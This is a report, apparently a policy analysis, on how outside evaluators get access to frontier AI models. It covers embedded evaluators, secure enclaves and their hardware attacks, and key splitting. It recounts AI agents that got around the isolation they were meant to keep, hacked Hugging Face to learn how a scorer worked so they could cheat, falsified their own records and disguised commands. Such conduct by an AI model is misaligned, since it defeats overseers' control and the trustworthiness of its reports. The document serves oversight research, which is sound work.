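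A cap tight enough to prevent imitation would also prevent many tests. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to a billion tokens across its ten attempts at The Last Ones. A million answers of 2,000 characters amount to roughly half a billion tokens, although much of the institute's allowance was presumably text that the model read rather than wrote. Any paying customer can also try to collect outputs for imitation, though they are usually less detailed. To guard against a tester doing this, the developer would have to rely on its contract with the testing body and on someone checking the logs for questions that have little to do with the test.

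## Testers on the developer's premises

A developer can also have testers work in its building, usually on its computers. There they can examine things that aren't available through an interface, such as training code and the logs of past runs, and talk to the employees who understand those logs. The industry calls these testers embedded evaluators. Interest in them grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and left most of the evidence about why they did it on OpenAI's servers.

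A developer can let visiting testers run experiments on the weights without giving them custody, by preventing them from copying the file. RAND proposed this restriction for some of a developer's own researchers. A promise of "employee-level access" doesn't settle whether testers can copy the weights, because some employees' accounts can read them out. Requiring visitors to use company laptops stops them from carrying files out on their own machines, but they can still disclose what they remember.

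### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the attack, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The three researchers were Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They confirm all of this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

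The investigators' account makes some of the limits look milder. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't query it either. Six of the seven questions closely matched ones METR had proposed for such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged their behaviour. OpenAI withheld some figures and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

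The six days are a more serious concern. OpenAI first agreed to two, at the end of July, then invited the team back twice in August to address questions and gaps in the data. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board, only on the last visit. Throughout, they had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on the transcripts OpenAI picked.

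Even so, the investigators learned that OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another during hacking exercises in which OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages in a shared software repository, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The transcripts also showed why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Some exercises were impossible because of design mistakes, and agents stuck on these looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and had little need to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Some agents also practised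 falsifying their own records, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had successfully disguised commands as different ones.

Testing through an interface could not have uncovered any of this, because reconstructing what many agents had already done required logs and raw reasoning that only OpenAI held.

The team could partly check whether OpenAI had given it everything. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant traffic on the board. However, the messages also came from OpenAI, which had collected them on 20 July. By then, according to the company, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the record in any important way, but they can't rule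 it out.

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The agents produced over a thousand pages and made errors that the team didn't notice for some time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The broad findings about numbers and motives are probably reliable because they rest on many messages and transcripts, but anecdotes that depend on one agent's summary of another deserve more caution.

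The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. A government deciding whether a developer may keep running such agents would want answers to all four questions. METR had acknowledged that an investigation broad enough to trace root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

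### What the companies pledged and what they have done

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said that the evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations over the details, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

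Anthropic has since come closer to its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR doesn't need approval to publish. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

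METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Since the announcement, METR has published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. The first appeared only five days after the announcement, so it must have drawn largely on earlier work.

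OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, will help monitor training. This will mainly benefit OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi reasonably compares it to contract work.

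| Assessor and host | People and time | What they can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 3 people, 6 days | Transcripts and messages on request; nine researchers interviewed | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 people | Internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Redactions in narrow categories only |
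| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; pre-approved staff | Redactions of confidential material; staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

None of the OpenAI agreements provides what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded work and that it expects to deepen the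 relationships (all in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

Narrow access can still be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. But a team with a fixed subject can't follow evidence that leads elsewhere, and being able to do that is the main reason to put people inside a company.

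The two companies have named only private organisations as evaluators. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is among them, so governments get the same information from the published reports as everyone else.

The White House accord of 29 September encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Reuters found nothing in the one-page accord about how to conduct the reviews, so an auditor has no guaranteed access to models, logs or staff. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another signatory could apparently hire an auditor who only reads documents and interviews managers.

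### Government-led inspection of a vendor's code

Britain has tried a version of this arrangement with the state in charge. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 because British telecoms companies were buying network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that the government didn't fully trust. The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions from which its software was built. They held the security clearance that Britain requires for regular access to top-secret material, but Huawei employed them.

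Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that this amounted to self-policing. A government review concluded that the staff should stay on Huawei's payroll, since employees would have fuller access to its products, code and engineers than outsiders would. Instead, the government set up an oversight board in 2014 under a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The board included Huawei executives as well as officials and people from the telecoms industry. It commissioned a yearly audit of whether the centre was working independently of the company.

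The board concluded in its early reports that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks. In 2018 and again in 2019, it said it could give only limited assurance. One reason was that inspectors couldn't confirm that the code they had reviewed was the code running in British networks. They had the source code, but Huawei's build process didn't let them reliably compile it into a program that matched the one in use. Embedded evaluators have the same problem if the checkpoint they test in the developer's office differs from the model its customers use.

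The inspections did reveal the quality of Huawei's engineering. The 2019 report described a mobile base station with software that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the encryption software RAND cited as an example of a shared weakness. Each out-of-date copy could carry flaws that newer versions had fixed. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to Chinese state interference.

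These damaging reports appeared even though Huawei paid for the centre. The British government led the board that wrote them and could restrict the company's sales in Britain, so Huawei had reason to keep cooperating. The US government has comparable power over American AI developers as a customer and, as the June order against Anthropic showed, through export controls. Britain has much less power over AI developers, since the most capable ones are based abroad and don't depend on British sales the way Huawei's network business there did.

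Microsoft offers a lighter form of inspection. Its Government Security Program has let participating governments examine source code for Windows and other products since 2003. In 2014 the company opened a Transparency Center at its headquarters near Seattle, and it later added others in cities including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. At these centres, officials can inspect code in a secure room to check it for back doors.

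A similar reading room would be of limited use for an AI model, because experts can learn almost nothing from reading its weights the way they would read a program's code. Inspectors would have to run the model to learn what it does. They could usefully read the ordinary software around it, including training scripts, classifiers and the systems that monitor agents.

### Taking a secret test into a private building

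The Huawei inspectors had security clearances, but they were examining a company's secrets. In a classified test of an AI model, the government also brings its own secrets into the developer's building.

In the United States, a company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified material. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and officials look into foreign ownership and influence. Employees who will see the material need personal clearances, which can take months and normally go only to citizens, excluding many researchers at companies that recruit worldwide. The most sensitive intelligence also requires an accredited room, called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), with strict controls on who enters and which devices they carry.

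A cleared room protects the questions only until the tester submits them. If a cable connects the room to the developer's ordinary servers, uncleared employees may be able to read the questions there. To avoid this, the developer could install the model inside the room. A terabyte of weights is too large for the memory of any single AI chip in common use, so the room would need a large server with its own power and cooling.

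Whether this adds a custodian depends on who controls that server. If the developer's own cleared employees run it, no new organisation gains custody, although the weights are now in one more place. If the agency insists on running it because it holds secret questions, the agency has custody even though the server never left the developer's building. The same conflict returns when the test ends, because the agency won't want disks with classified answers to leave its control, and the developer won't want the agency to keep disks with the weights on them. Destroying the disks in front of both parties would settle this, but the hardware would be lost.

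Reuters reports that the measures under discussion to protect trade secrets include having a developer's employees watch embedded teams at work. But an employee observing a classified test would need a clearance and would see the questions, which the agency may be trying to keep from the company. An allied tester such as UK AISI would also be working on foreign soil, and Britain would need American agreement on how to protect its secrets there.

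These burdens are easiest to justify for the few tests that depend on secret knowledge. For most questions about a model's abilities, an agency could measure the same skill with an unclassified task, without using the room.

### Depth of access and dependence on the host

Embedded evaluators can see more than any other outsiders, but their host can restrict or end their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Wijk and colleagues admit that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected their judgement when they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face inquiry, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can allow for this pressure because it was disclosed, but nobody outside can measure its effect.

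The host's employees may feel a similar pressure. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The inquiry had relied on conversations with nine of OpenAI's researchers to understand its data, and whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who saw them may say less to the next evaluator.

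Rotating the evaluators would make them less likely to grow too close to the developer. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, objects that banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established process, and that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

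Rotating evaluators has a drawback, since newcomers take time to become useful. The Hugging Face team deepened its understanding considerably on each return visit. The developers' proposal to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single host.

Outside funding removes one source of pressure on evaluators, but it matters less than who can end their access. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, although evaluators had argued in an open letter that they shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that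 would fund their own work. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face inquiry, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and still felt pressure to keep the relationship going.

A firm right to publish goes further, because the host can't suppress a finding it dislikes. METR's terms at Anthropic come close. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove the supporting evidence, so that readers have to trust Apollo. Neither agreement prevents the company from declining to renew. A legal right of entry would prevent that, and a requirement that the developer always host some accredited evaluator might too, provided that the developer couldn't choose a more lenient one.

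A company could often show officials details that it has good reason to keep from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and, in some cases, give regulators the full one. An agency that received full reports could learn much of what embedded evaluators know without sending anyone into the building or holding the weights, though it would have to trust evaluators it hadn't chosen.

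## Secure enclaves: a secret government test on a secret company model

The developer can see the government's questions if the test runs through an interface, but running it on the government's own computers means handing over the weights. Putting the server in a guarded room in the developer's building doesn't solve this, because one side still has to control the server. A secure enclave may keep both the questions and the weights secret. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator isn't meant to be able to read. Each side can send its material in, and only the agreed results come out.

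Cloud companies already rent enclaves to customers who don't want the company to see their data. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data its owners won't share, has adapted enclaves for AI testing in two published trials. The first, in 2024, involved Anthropic and UK AISI but used only public material. The second, in 2026, used a secret model and secret questions, but Google supplied the model, the servers and the service that verified the servers.

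### What each side wants to hide

Developers want to keep their weights from outsiders. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that they may even want to keep them from some of their own staff.

Testers want to keep their questions out of the developer's training data and, if the questions are based on secret information, to prevent the developer from seeing them at all. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the second trial, cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which found strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to log the questions, but its staff could still accidentally include them in a later training run.

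Until now, the tester has usually taken the risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

### How an enclave test works

The enclaves in both trials protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Earlier enclaves protected single programs and had too little memory for most machine learning, according to *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes a similar design for safety benchmarks. Intel builds the newer kind into its server processors as TDX, and AMD does so as SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work, has a matching feature.

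The protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to learn these numbers. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An operator who copied the memory or removed the disks should find only scrambled data.

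Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the data out, so both sides need to know exactly which software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. The chip puts the measurements in a signed report called an attestation.

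Nobody can tell from a fingerprint alone what a program does, so the design calls for reproducible builds. The software's developers publish the source code and a procedure that always turns it into the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can read the code, rebuild the file and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation. If someone has substituted different software, one person who honestly rebuilds the file can expose it.

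Approving the code is harder, because the developer's program for running the model and the tester's program for scoring it may both contain secrets. OpenMined's software, PySyft, collects the code and runs nothing until both sides approve it. Each side may black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The two sides can write their programs using mock versions of the model and the questions, as in the flexible-query scheme that Casper and colleagues describe.

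Each side checks the attestation report for itself before it sends any secrets. It verifies the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. It also confirms that the report contains a random number it just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, and each side uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that should end inside the enclave. The developer then sends the weights, and the tester sends the questions.

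The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party the two agreed on. It then deletes everything else and shuts down. The party that rents the machine can switch the enclave off early but has no other special privilege. If all this works, the government never has custody of the weights and the developer never sees the questions.

### Whom both sides must still trust

Both sides have to trust the chipmaker, because the lowest layers of the software are closed and nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider this tolerable. Every customer gets the same firmware, so the operator can't alter it to target one of them, and a user can refuse to use a machine with an outdated version. They conclude that the operator and the chipmaker would have to collude to cheat a user. This argument is strong when the operator is an ordinary cloud company,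 but weaker for a British or Singaporean agency, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American and answer to a government that may have its own interest in the test.

Outsiders also know less about Nvidia's enclave than about the design around it. The enclave is proprietary and partly undocumented, so for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct how it works.

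The software inside the enclave is another source of risk. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some configuration files after taking its measurements. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those files to run other code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. An AI test could have the same flaw if any part of the model's software loads after the enclave takes its measurements.

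An attacker can also divert a user's connection to the enclave. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research into a common method of connecting to enclaves, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. His team found that an attacker could make a user check a genuine machine but encrypt data for a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The attack is possible because an attestation identifies the software but not where the machine is. PySyft's enclave creates a key at start-up that is meant to prevent this kind of diversion, but it is unclear whether it would withstand the attack.

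### The 2024 trial and CAISI's agreement

Anthropic and UK AISI didn't risk any secrets in the first trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of its own. UK AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

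With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, so people spent about 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation. The participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

Because nothing was secret, the trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but not that either would trust it with something valuable, as OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The tester could also see the model's full architecture. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but a developer would usually want to hide it.

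On 27 March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement between the American tester and OpenMined on testing AI when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national-security reasons. The results are supposed to inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no developer or planned test. Its examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and on productivity, which are very different from the questions an intelligence agency would want to keep secret.

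### Gemini against private questions

Google DeepMind announced the second trial on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 and an Intel processor with TDX in Google's cloud.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing non-profit, ran the first test. It used reserve questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, whose subjects included weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government tester, then ran private prompts it had designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't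 see the prompts or the replies.

The paper reports no scores, so it doesn't show how safe the model is. The trial's main achievement was getting Google's security, legal and engineering staff to agree to put a proprietary model into the enclave, and a government tester to agree to put in its private questions. Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous, since the whole model ran on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

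Trask, Messing and colleagues admit three gaps in the protection. The first is that the testers couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting it to use only open-source operations would have been too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted this. But testers rely on that inspection to be sure the developer's code won't copy the questions out, so AVERI had to trust Google about the parts it couldn't check.

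The operating system's builds also weren't independently reproducible. Its source code is open, outsiders have validated the build process, and Google publishes the expected measurements. But each build takes private signing keys as inputs, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical copy. A tester could confirm that the enclave's measurement matched the one Google published but couldn't calculate it themselves.

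Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

| What both sides must trust | Who was responsible in the 2026 trial |
|---|---|
| The main processor and its closed firmware | Intel |
| The AI processor and its enclave | Nvidia |
| Physical control of the machine | Google |
| The operating system inside the enclave | Google |
| The service that vouches for the enclave | Google |
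| The code that runs the model | Google |
| The software that manages the test | OpenMined |

An enclave is supposed to protect the tester from the machine's operator, and here the operator, Google, was also the developer of the model under test. Normally the operator would have to collude with the chipmaker to cheat, but that assurance doesn't hold if the operator's own service verifies the enclave. Google could in principle have approved an enclave running different software. Nothing suggests that it did, and a benchmark body may reasonably accept that risk, but an agency with classified questions shouldn't.

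This gap looks fixable, because a test can run on a cloud that doesn't belong to the developer, as the 2024 trial did. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also point out that anyone can run the service that checks attestations, so a government could run its own. Opening the model's code to inspection looks like more work, since the developer would have to rewrite the code for each model.

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Fifteen of the paper's thirty authors work for Google and eight for OpenMined. Their openness about the gaps counts in their favour. CENSUS, a security firm that examined the same type of Google machine, provides some outside support. Its report, *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended but that some weaknesses needed attention.

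The paper puts the loss in computing performance at less than 5%, but the team took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and didn't measure it in the trial. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, measured the delay on its own prototype and reported in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) that an enclave added just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. Nobody had audited that prototype for security, but the two figures suggest that speed is not a serious obstacle on a single processor. Trask, Messing and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing.

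### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Researchers have repeatedly defeated these enclaves by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. An attacker who already controls the machine's operating system can carry it out in three minutes, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The team extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations, according to its statement in The Hacker News (2025).

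The attack also undermined Nvidia's enclave, although the team didn't break the AI processor itself. As SecurityWeek explains, Nvidia's system relies on the enclave in the main processor to establish trust. With the stolen keys, an attacker can run an AI model without protection and still pass the check.

In September 2026, a second team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, published a more powerful attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). They built an interposer called DDRop from parts that cost $159. It drops chosen memory updates, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. This works because Intel and AMD designed their enclaves to handle large amounts of memory and left out a check that the data is up to date. After one brief visit to install the board, the attacker can do the rest through software.

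The researchers had the most success against Intel TDX, the type of enclave in the Google trial. They read a protected machine's memory, then restored the original data so that the victim saw no sign of tampering. They also forged an attestation, so that a machine running an attacker's code could pass as one running trusted software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the memory-reading attack works only in TDX's default mode. The optional, stronger mode doesn't stop the forgery. AMD's enclave is also vulnerable, but less so.

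SC Media reported at the time that Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail but did not plan to fix it. The companies also acknowledged the DDRop findings, but said the attack is outside what their products are designed to resist because it needs physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software update can remove the weakness.

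The companies have treated flaws that don't require physical access differently. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let a machine's operator run code inside a protected AMD machine. AMD had released updates for most affected products before the researchers disclosed the flaw in January 2026. It also issued firmware updates for Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April. Fabricked used only software to give a malicious operator full access to protected memory (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). After such an update, a user can refuse to send data to any machine with the older firmware.

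Even that defence depends on the secrets burned into the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one of AMD's server processors. Someone with such a secret could presumably sign a false report that an unsafe machine was up to date.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for customers who mainly fear remote hackers, or who rent from a large cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect. It is much less reasonable for two parties who want an enclave because they don't trust whoever runs the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly object that confidential computing, the industry's name for this technology, is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which always has physical access to its own servers.

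### When a government hosts the machine

Both OpenMined trials ran in commercial clouds. An agency with classified questions may insist on a machine in its own building, where it would have the two things a DDRop attacker needs: control of the host's software and time alone with the hardware. The agency could start a virtual machine containing its own code and forge the attestation to match the software both sides had approved. The developer's check would succeed, the developer would send in the weights, and the agency's code could save them to disk, perhaps without the developer ever finding out.

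The agency may not intend to do this. But custody depends on what a party can do, and an agency with physical control of the machine and access to a published attack that costs $159 could obtain the weights. It is safer to count it as a custodian, along with anyone who could bribe one of its technicians. Dividing the decryption keys among several parties wouldn't help by itself, because the weights must be unencrypted inside the enclave for the model to run. An enclave on a classified government network would have the same weakness.

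If the developer hosts the machine, the same attacks threaten the government's questions instead. Losing questions is usually less damaging than losing weights, because the agency can write new questions but the developer can't recall a stolen model. Exceptions include questions that reveal an intelligence source or a software flaw the agency still hopes to use. Most tests contain nothing that sensitive, so it is normally better for the developer to host the machine.

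A commercial cloud that already runs the model for customers may be better still. It probably already has the weights, so hosting the test there would add no custodian, and it has less reason than the developer to look at the questions. The government would still have to trust the cloud company's technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders among those who could install an interposer, along with people who tamper with equipment during delivery and authorities that compel access. Compelled access matters to an allied tester such as UK AISI if its questions run on servers in the United States.

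If a government must host the machine, ordinary physical security can make an attack harder. The two sides could install the server together, seal the memory slots and keep cameras on the case. The developer would also have to confirm the machine's location in person, because the attestation wouldn't prove it. These measures would require the developer's staff to visit, which may be difficult in a classified building.

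### Larger models, cyber tests and white-box work

The 2026 trial used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Just storing a terabyte of weights would take at least 13 such processors, so a test of the largest models would need a cluster of enclaves with encrypted links between them. Trask, Messing and colleagues name this as their next step. Every machine would have to pass attestation, and a forged report from one of them would expose its share of the weights. The timing of traffic on the encrypted links could also leak information, a problem the 2024 trial's report had already raised. Nvidia's Rubin generation extends encryption to a whole rack of processors (VentureBeat), which should help with the links, but neither trial used it.

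Cyber tests like The Last Ones raise a different difficulty because the model has to reach a simulated network. In the 2026 trial, the enclave only had to feed the model a set of prompts and pass its replies to the tester. The simulated network could run inside a second enclave, or the government could keep it on its own machines and exchange messages with the model. Keeping it outside is simpler and leaves the government in control of its test, but it opens a connection through which a malicious tester's code could send out the weights.

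A cap on outgoing data would largely deal with this. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical 15.4-hour Zero Energy run uses 73.1 million tokens. At about four characters per token, that is about 290 megabytes, or 5.3 kilobytes a second, even if every token had to cross the connection. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would therefore be enough for the test, while a thief who used all of it for the whole run would get about 0.06% of a terabyte.

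Supervision is harder to arrange because the enclave hides the session from the developer, who could no longer notice if the tester misused the model or an agent went out of scope. Relying on the tester alone would be risky, since UK AISI took about three days to notice its agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026. The two sides could agree to run a classifier inside the enclave that alerts the developer to possible problems without revealing the text that triggered the alert. The developer would then need the tester's help to find out what had happened.

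Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could even make cyber tests safer. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the measurement would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. The mechanism they describe doesn't clearly do this, because it measures each layer of software as it loads, and the WhatsApp audit showed how later changes can escape such measurements. The enclave would have to keep measuring throughout the test to catch a model that tampered with its surroundings partway through.

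White-box testing could benefit most from enclaves, but it is also the hardest kind to approve. A tester who suspects a model of sandbagging on a classified technique could fine-tune it on a correct example, but without an enclave would have to show the developer that example. An enclave would let the tester keep the example secret, and the retrained copy of the model would disappear when the enclave shut down.

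The developer, however, would have to make sure that the tester's program didn't return the weights or enough internal values to reconstruct them. It would also have to let the tester's program refer to particular layers without revealing the whole architecture. OpenMined's proposed solution, in which the tester writes instructions that the enclave later applies to the hidden model, was still unfinished in both trials.

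Investigators also change their programs as they learn, and under the current procedure both sides must approve each change. At the pace of the 2024 trial, ten revisions would take about four and a half hours, and a real developer would review code that touches its weights much more carefully than the trial's GPT-2 test required. The parties could save time by approving a set of operations in advance, such as fine-tuning on the tester's examples and returning only a capped number of answers. This would cover the retraining that has worked best so far, but not an investigation that needed an operation outside the set.

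## Splitting the keys to the weights among several parties

A developer can encrypt its weights, so that someone who copies the file also needs the key to use it. The key is much smaller than the file, typically 256 bits compared with a terabyte, and the developer can divide it so that no single holder can unlock the weights. Under m-of-n control, unlocking them requires any *m* of the *n* people or organisations that hold a piece of the key. A government could hold one piece, which would give it some power over the model without its own copy of the weights. How much power depends on the m-of-n rule and on which machine runs the unlocked model.

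### Secret sharing

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. To split a key among three holders so that any two can recover it, the developer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each holder a different point on the line.

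A small example can use arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17. If the secret is 7 and the random slope is 5, the line is

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17).

The shares are the values of the line 7 + 5x at x = 1, 2 and 3. These are 12, 17 and 22, which reduce to 12, 0 and 5 modulo 17. If holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, they find that the line changes by 5 − 12 = −7 over two steps. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. Subtracting the slope from the first share gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

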